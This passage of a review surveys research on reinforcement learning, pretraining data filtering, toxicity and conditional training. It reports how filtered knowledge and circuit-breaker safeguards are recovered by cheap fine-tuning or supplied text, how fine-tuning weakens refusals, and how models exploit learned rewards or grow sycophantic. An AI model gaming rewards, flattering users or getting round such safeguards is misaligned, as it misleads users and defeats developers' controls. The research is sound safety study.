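Partial credit also produced the clearest case of expansion. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by their colored tape. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

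With a reward only for fully correct programs, the model learned nothing. The researchers then trained it in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Fully correct programs remained below 1%.
2. After that, only fully correct programs earned a reward. For about 450 steps, successes still stayed below 1%. Then they rose suddenly, and the model learned to solve the whole family.

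The model's 12,800 failures before training suggest that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it occasionally found the right approach. Either way, partial credit turned a hopeless search into a practical one. But on a harder family of puzzles, the model had no full successes even with partial credit.

Training on related puzzles can also help if they call for similar reasoning. The family that the model mastered involved finding patterns in tape. Practice with other pattern puzzles prepared the model well for it, but practice with equally difficult puzzles about reading the colors as binary numbers did not.

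Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After learning skills separately, it solved 60–70% of tests that combined two of them, such as a moving container and gravity. It solved almost none of the tests with a new kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to establish when reinforcement learning reaches behavior the base model lacks. They pretrained small models on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 never did, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Reinforcement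 learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on longer problems.

They conclude from this that reinforcement learning produces real gains only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of the model's ability, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They argue that Yue and colleagues found no expansion of ability because base models already know standard math and programming tasks well.

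Another experiment used the same kind of arithmetic in two settings; for example, one problem might be about animals in a zoo and another about teachers in a school. Half the problems in reinforcement learning came from the second setting. When the simplest problems from that setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the model didn't learn to solve problems in that setting during reinforcement learning. Raising the share to 1% was enough for it to learn to solve even problems with 20 operations.

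### Component skills and whole solutions

AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had written down, so models do more than repeat recorded behavior. But a new proof can consist of familiar steps, and a model may have learned all the steps without ever having combined them.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes to settle the dispute by measuring, before reinforcement learning starts, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each component skill when told which one to use. If it can do both, reinforcement learning amplifies behavior the model already has. If it has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, it has a composition problem, which reinforcement learning may or may not solve. If it lacks a skill, it probably needs other training first.

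Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carried 1. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds, and a response earned a reward only if every step was correct. Small models learned different parts of the task from examples before they all went through the same reinforcement learning. These are the success rates on a single attempt for two of the three models:

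| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B, before → after | Gemma-3-1B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

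In the third row, both models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own but solved none of the test problems. Reinforcement learning then improved only Gemma. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

So the results support the importance of complete solutions more than that of component skills. In the second row, the models had almost no success with the second operation on its own, but they learned to use it inside combinations. Qu acknowledges that measures of component skills haven't yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

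Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a model needs examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. Qu describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that, with chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning taught models that had seen two-part chains to solve longer ones, but brought no improvement when the earlier examples contained no chains.

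*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about fictional people that combine a memorized fact with one given in the prompt. Models fine-tuned directly on these combined questions reached 90% accuracy on familiar types of question but only 18% on those with unfamiliar relationships. Models that first learned the two skills separately and then went through reinforcement learning did much better on the unfamiliar ones. These models had already answered 24–35% of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so there were plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

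The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved throughout its pretraining on 50 billion tokens. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, this raised success on grade-school math from about 2% to 18%, though some runs at this early stage failed. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained copies improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

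Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others observed comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their math experiments and still saw narrowing. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the base model to overtake the model trained with reinforcement learning. The Qwen models may also have seen many worked solutions in pretraining, which could have much the same effect as fine-tuning.

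Bansal and colleagues also compared ways to make reinforcement learning more effective on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in math and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large. So for math and programming, pretraining data strongly affect how hard a behavior is to learn. None of these experiments demonstrates a hard limit, because better rewards, a few demonstrations or different pretraining data often turned failure into success.

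### From mathematics to values

Good conduct seldom requires a long, improbable sequence of steps, as a proof does, so a base model that almost never solves a competition problem may still write an honest reply fairly often. Reinforcement learning would then only need to make such replies more frequent. If it can only amplify behavior the base model already shows, that limit would matter less for values than for reasoning.

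Low frequency can still be a problem. In the business plan example, the base model gives the candid response C in 0.1% of conversations. In the film-line experiment, models that started between 0.3% and 0.5% made little progress in the training time available. A developer who rewarded only full candor might see similarly slow progress, but could avoid this by adding a few demonstrations or giving partial credit.

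For values, pass@k is also less useful as a measure of success. An assistant that gives an honest answer once in 256 attempts isn't honest, because users normally see one answer. For harmful behavior, developers want even pass@1,000 to be low. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand conversations. Narrowing a model's behavior can therefore be an advantage if training removes the harmful behavior and keeps the good behavior.

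In Wu and colleagues' study, single-attempt success improved overall, but the model stopped solving some questions it had occasionally solved before. Training for candor could similarly make a model more candid in most conversations while eliminating the occasional candid reply in a few kinds of situation. An average score would hide this loss. These experiments didn't test whether it happens with values.

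Rewards are also harder to get right for goals such as helpfulness and safety. For these goals, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining automatic checks, a judge that applies written criteria, and reward models calibrated to human judgments. The goals can also conflict, as when following an instruction would be unsafe. *What Broke & Why* warns that a model can find the gaps in a learned reward, while flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests.

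A judge can easily give partial credit for conduct by scoring whether a reply mentions the license problem, explains it and stays kind. But partial credit can encourage near misses. In the film-line experiment, a model that already knew the line did worse when rewarded for similarity than when rewarded for the exact line, probably because close approximations also scored well. An assistant might similarly learn to hint at a problem without stating it.

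Clay and colleagues also tested random rewards, the extreme case of an unreliable judge. Training with them on a small set of math prompts improved a Qwen math model but cut an OLMo 3 model's score on grade-school math from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards on narrow prompts strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. This explanation fits the Qwen result better than the OLMo one, because OLMo's answers were mostly right before the training. Either way, when the reward carries little information, the outcome depends heavily on the starting model.

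Many questions of value involve a choice between two behaviors that the model already has, such as flattery and candor. The closest parallel is Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which different solution formats competed. Reinforcement learning could reach either format, but a change in the pretraining data could lead it to the worse one. If the same is true of everyday values, bias from the pretraining data is a greater concern than whether reinforcement learning can reach the better behavior. The analogy is weak, however, because the reward favored a format only indirectly, through its accuracy. A reward that directly favors candor could have a stronger effect.

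Training a model on its own answers can also strengthen a bad habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies a method that trains a model to respond consistently when the prompt changes, using its own responses as targets. The method increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by an average of 19.8% in versions of a base Llama model. In versions of the same model that had been through post-training, the average effect was close to zero. The method reinforces good behavior in models that usually respond well.

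The findings about math probably apply best to long tasks. An AI agent that manages someone's accounts may have to notice an error, remember the limits on its authority, stop, and tell the user. It might do each of these reliably when asked and still almost never do all of them unprompted, like the models that could perform both string operations but couldn't combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on complete multi-step tasks because this also improved the individual skills. Practicing the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

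In Qu's experiments, a few hundred combined examples were enough to get reinforcement learning started. Developers could write similar examples for an agent's duties, or add documents about how AI systems behave to the midtraining data. In situations nobody foresaw, the agent has to generalize from its earlier training. Sun and colleagues' model did well on new combinations of familiar skills but almost always failed on new kinds of problems.

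## Removing material from pretraining data

Most gaps in pretraining data are accidental, and nobody has a list of them. Developers create others on purpose through data filtering, which removes text about subjects such as biological weapons before pretraining. Researchers can directly test what these deliberate gaps do to a model, because they know what they removed and can train a second model on the full data for comparison. The experiments in this section removed knowledge and skills, so applying their results to values requires further argument.

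### From word lists to classifiers

A pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. Keyword filters use the least, but they remove too much, because a word like "pathogen" appears in advice on washing lettuce as well as in weapons research. A classifier, a small network that estimates the probability that a document is about the unwanted topic, makes fewer of these mistakes but uses much more compute per document.

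O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combined the two in a filter for text related to biological weapons:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the topic and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stay in without further checks.
3. A classifier reads the rest. It has learned from about 198,000 labeled examples, including ordinary biology papers that it should let through.
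4. The filter removes every document that the classifier scores above a chosen threshold.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted material that it catches, and its precision is the share of what it removes that is unwanted. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are unwanted, and the word list flags 84,200 documents, including 980 of the unwanted ones. Its recall is 98% and its precision is about 1%. If the classifier then checks the flagged documents, confirming 95% of the unwanted ones and mislabeling 2% of the others as unwanted, recall falls to 93% and precision rises to 36%. The second stage keeps more than 81,000 harmless documents in the data but lets 49 more unwanted ones through.

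### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The main versions differed in how much the filter removed:

| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, by word list | 4.96%, by word list and classifier |
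| Strong filter | 8.42%, by word list | 9.36%, by word list |

For both filtered models, the researchers used only the word list to filter data for the main part of pretraining, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, and on this one, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss of ability on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

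The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the standard version of the test, so it wasn't an expert, and the filtered models were missing a fairly modest amount of knowledge.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

Post-training can lower the same scores. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. It did about as well as filtering on the first round of tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed where they were. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden the knowledge, and the filtered models had little to recover.

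In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the missing topic itself. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make.

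So the gap made the knowledge harder to recover, but anyone with the right documents could still do so with little effort. It took even less effort when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the models were both trained further and given passages.

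This can be useful for a company that runs a model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

Actively degrading a model's knowledge of a topic can set it back further than filtering alone, depending on the method. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false information about the topic during midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made the models more familiar with biological language. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success in *DETER* by alternating normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens to catch up with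 an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because a document about one thing often contains a little of something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from occasional French sentences quoted on English pages. To remove every such fragment, a document filter would have to throw away a lot of good English.

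In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. For example, the filter might remove a sentence on the symptoms of a disease from a news story about a refugee camp and leave the rest.

They labeled the tokens with a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. The second rule helps the filter catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not only the word "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides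 of a token, since only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

There are two ways to filter a marked token. Masking leaves it in the text but removes it from the training objective, which becomes

Σ_t k_t · ln π(a_t | x, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

where k_t is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model reads the medical words as context but gets no training in predicting them. Removal also replaces each marked token with a blank, so the model never sees it. Neither method penalizes the model for writing about medicine.

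For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need only about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as badly as a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 to predict it as badly as one trained with token removal. The gap grew with size because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and in free conversation one of them incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

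The figure of 7,000 doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times the effort. Rathi and Radford measured that separately, by counting the medical tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining:

| Method, at 1.8 billion parameters | Tokens needed to catch up, relative to unlearning |
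|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The two measurements differ so much because a filtered model starts with English and a good deal of biology already learned, much like a biology graduate who enters medical school.

Maiwald and colleagues also found a large effect that was cheap to reverse, in models that read protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while filtered models improved only 36% as much. Filtering made almost no difference on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed hardly any. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance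 cost at most about $80 in computing time.

The two studies differ on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to catch up in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share of their pretraining tokens in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, at least for predicting sequences.

Scale might eventually weaken filtering in another way. Rathi and Radford found that even a few labeling errors make a filter much less effective. They warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few supplied in the prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have trillions.

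### Alignment on a topic the model hardly knows

One might expect a filtered model to be harder to align on the missing topic, since it has trouble recognizing what it is supposed to be careful about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new questions, they found:

- The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
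- The model trained with token masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- The model trained with document filtering generalized badly. It refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A gap in knowledge doesn't have to hinder alignment, and one kind of gap made it easier. Rathi and Radford think the model trained on data with tokens removed learned a simple rule, to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. That rule is enough if the model should respond the same way to the whole topic. It doesn't help a model treat different medical questions differently, and the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

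Many values require such distinctions. A model that cares about a user's safety should answer a question about a normal dose of a painkiller and respond differently to one about an overdose, but it can't do that if it can't tell the two apart. In the business plan example, a filter that removed everything about licenses would make response C, the clear and kind explanation of the license problem, very unlikely. A fully candid model might still praise the plan because it wouldn't recognize the problem. Missing facts can therefore limit how a model acts on a value even if they don't affect the value itself.

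*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this loss. It argues that dangerous and useful knowledge in a field share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so removing one tends to damage the other. The proposed method keeps each hazardous sentence in the data and puts a marker in front of it during continued pretraining. The knowledge stays in the network, so for models that anyone can download and retrain, this approach probably gives up the main advantage of filtering.

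### Skills built from ordinary parts

Developers of specialized biology models already filter their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and that those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Several developers of leading language models have also mentioned filtering harmful material, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details as of 2025 about what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

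The Chinese company Moonshot was more specific in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with openly released weights. As Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains, Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the rise to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding material. It also tested a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the share of exploitation tasks that each model solved:

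| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

One reason is that the cuts came after the original pretraining. K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. This makes the case a weaker test of pretraining filters than the experiments with models trained from scratch.

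Whether filtering works probably also depends on the skill. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with strange input, write a program and fix it when it fails. Apart from the purpose, this is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A filter can remove the name of a particular virus strain and the known facts about it, because they appear in relatively few documents, but removing the ability to find errors in code would make the model bad at programming.

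In Qu's experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes taught models to combine skills they had practiced separately. If a model has all the component skills for hacking and goes through a lot of reinforcement learning on coding, removing explicit examples of hacking from its pretraining data may only delay when it learns to combine them.

### Facts and dispositions

Filtering may work less well on dispositions, such as honesty or cruelty, than on factual knowledge. Filtering worked for biology, but other researchers had found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A propensity to be toxic, to go along with harmful requests or to follow a set of principles doesn't require precise knowledge, so they think a model can develop it from the remaining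 text.

Removing material from pretraining data also works better against behaviors that depend on many specific details. Suppose a laboratory procedure depends on 12 details, and a model that has never read about them guesses each correctly one time in ten. It would get the whole procedure right about once in a trillion attempts, which makes the procedure practically impossible to find by sampling. An insult doesn't depend on such details. A model that had never read one would still have learned the words "you", "are" and "useless" from other texts, and it might produce an insult within a few attempts because so many different sentences would count as one.

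A filtered model may also comply with a request for help with a weapon but give worthless instructions because it lacks the relevant facts. Filtering has made the response less dangerous without removing the model's tendency to comply, which would matter again as soon as the user supplied those facts.

If this is right, it should also hold for good dispositions. If the pretraining data lacks examples of some kind of honesty, a model can probably still learn it by combining related behaviors, though the gap could bias what later training produces.

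O'Brien and colleagues offer the distinction as a hypothesis, and other researchers draw it differently. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to character traits and to other sources of misaligned behavior, such as stories about AI systems that turn against people. They didn't test this, and their evidence concerns medical knowledge. Experiments with text about AI provide better evidence of whether they are right.

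### The same filter as a tool of censorship

Filtering works the same way for any topic. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They compare filtering with post-training and with controls on a finished model, and find that filtering takes the most money and expertise but makes the most fundamental change. A model can't report an event that its training data never mentioned, unless someone adds the information later. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove politically "problematic" text from training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology.

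Censorship can also spread to a model without anyone filtering its data. Ball and Hackemann describe studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the text available in that language.

A model's failure to discuss a topic doesn't show that its developer removed the topic from the pretraining data. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If Moonshot had removed the facts from all of its training data, the model should have been equally unable to state them in every language. Its behavior looks more like the result of post-training, or of differences between the texts available in each language.

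Ball and Hackemann call for competition among models with different owners, better audits and more public education, rather than an end to alignment research. Developers could also publish what they filter out, which few do, so that outsiders could at least debate which topics are removed.

The experiments on supplied text suggest that filtering may work better for a censor than for a developer worried about weapons. Someone who wants to misuse a model knows what is missing and can look for documents that contain it, but a student who has never heard of a massacre has no reason to look for an account of it to put in the prompt.

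## Keeping harmful examples in pretraining data

Some researchers argue that developers should keep harmful text in pretraining data because a model that has never read an insult may not recognize one, which would leave later training without a clear target. The strongest version of this claim is that developers can't train a model away from bad conduct unless it has already seen that conduct. Most of the evidence concerns toxic language, meaning text so rude or hateful that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion.

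### What toxicity filters achieve and what they lose

Removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a model less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text, with and without removing documents above a chosen toxicity score. They had each model continue each harmless prompt 25 times. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of prompts. With the strictest filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, this fell to 17%. Human raters also judged the filtered model's writing less toxic.

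But the strictest filter also left the model predicting text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss in quality was larger for sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless text by or about minorities, so the filter removes too much of it. The classifier still labeled some of the most strictly filtered model's outputs toxic. Of these, 30% contained the word "gay", and human raters considered most of the highest-scoring outputs harmless.

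Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can also make a model worse at identifying it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* with models of 1.5 billion parameters, even after fine-tuning them for the task. The models that identified toxic text best were pretrained on data with the least toxic documents removed. The strictest toxicity filter also lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.7%, possibly because it removed 39% of the data.

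### Why a separate feature is easier to suppress

Developers have to weigh these costs against the behavior of the finished assistant, not of the base model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, gave a geometric argument that more toxic text in pretraining could make the finished model less toxic.

As a network reads, it turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. A feature of the text, such as whether it is toxic, often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A network usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

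E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with another feature.

One way to suppress toxicity is to subtract some amount α of its direction v from the activations h while the model writes. This also changes any feature whose direction w overlaps with v:

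w · (h − αv) = w · h − α(w · v)

Suppose the other feature is bluntness and α is 10. With an overlap of 0.8, bluntness falls by 8, and a model that stops insulting people may also stop telling them that their business plan won't work. With an overlap of 0.2, bluntness falls by only 2, so a developer can suppress toxicity much more strongly before bluntness falls by 8.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested how entanglement depends on the data by training tiny networks that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The features were sequences of symbols from three generators, and the researchers varied how much of the training data came from one of them. When sequences from that generator were rare, their features were more entangled than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features, about 0.8. But with so few dimensions, giving one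 feature its own direction can push the others closer together.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For a more realistic test, Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version's training data contained the same amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. The largest dataset had about 26 billion tokens.

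Increasing the share of 4chan text up to 20% made the base models more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each of the 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. With 25% 4chan text, the probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher, and more heads had especially accurate probes. The steering method in the next test relies on such heads because it changes only the 30 with the most accurate probes.

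The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and each pair of scores comes from two sets of prompts. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 and 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 and 46.1 | 2.62 |
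| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 and 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 and 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 and 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 and 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 and 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 and 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 and 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 and 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 and 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 and 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 and 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 and 13.0 | 2.73 |

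The 4chan model is more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. The improvement is small with supervised fine-tuning and large with preference optimization, which barely raises the loss.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is a little misleading, because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. At a similar loss, the 4chan model with weak steering beats the clean model with medium steering. With medium steering, it beats the clean model with strong steering on the first set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but is slightly worse on the second (14.3 against 13.3).

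Above 10% 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. Adversarial prompts also succeeded less often against the 4chan model with strong steering, 38.5% of the time compared with 46%, but with 200 prompts this difference could be due to chance.

The explanation has less support than the result. The probes in Olmo-1B measure how well the heads separate toxic text from other text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other directions.

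The results also don't show that a model must be trained on examples of bad conduct to avoid it. Strong steering cut the clean model's toxicity by more than half. The clean model was probably still trained on some toxic text, since Welbl and colleagues estimated that 0.6% of documents in the same web collection were toxic. Extra toxic text made detoxification easier in these experiments, but none of them tested a model trained on no toxic text at all.

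### Marking the harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of using human preferences during pretraining, and conditional training worked best overall. In conditional training, a program scores every sentence in the training data and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, and after training the developer starts each response with the "good" marker.

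If the model learns the frequencies perfectly, the marker changes its probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, good) = π(y | x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

In the business plan example, 99.9% of the recorded responses praise the plan, and the other 0.1% explain the license problem. If the scoring program marks only the candid responses as good, the model responds candidly every time it is given a "good" marker, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to search for that behavior. But if the program mistakenly marks 1% of the flattering responses as good, only about 9% of the responses marked "good" are candid. So conditional training can make rare good behavior easy to elicit, as long as the data contain it and the scoring is very accurate.

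In Korbak and colleagues' experiments on models with 124 million parameters, conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and mostly preserved the models' abilities. Filtering reduced bad output nearly as much or more, but it reduced the models' abilities more on two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. Starting conditional training halfway through pretraining worked less well than using it from the beginning. Even the best models gave worse output as an automated attacker refined its prompts, with no sign of leveling off after ten rounds.

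*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a similar method of adding the toxicity score, or a sentence about it, to the training text. Li, Chen and colleagues tried both versions, and their 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the models trained with either version.

### Rewriting it

Labeled text still contains the abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages. The model turned moderately harmful text into educational material. For example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The most harmful text became dialogues in which someone politely refuses a request, which the model then turned into moral lessons. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies rewriting to 4chan text, aiming to remove the abuse and keep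 any useful facts.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them all the same instruction training, which included refusals. At that point the models almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on grade-school math, which is harmless but can weaken refusals, and tested them again:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
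|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

The second row supports keeping some harmful material, since the model trained on only the safest text was easier to misuse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never learned how to respond to unsafe content. But the improvements in the last three rows came from text that describes harm or shows someone refusing to take part in it. Learning about cruelty helped these models, and they could do so without training on a lot of cruel writing. The added text also demonstrated good responses, so part of the gain may come from more examples of the desired behavior.

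### When to start

Maini and colleagues used their methods from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested later starts. They trained their models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, only on safe text at first. They added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or never.

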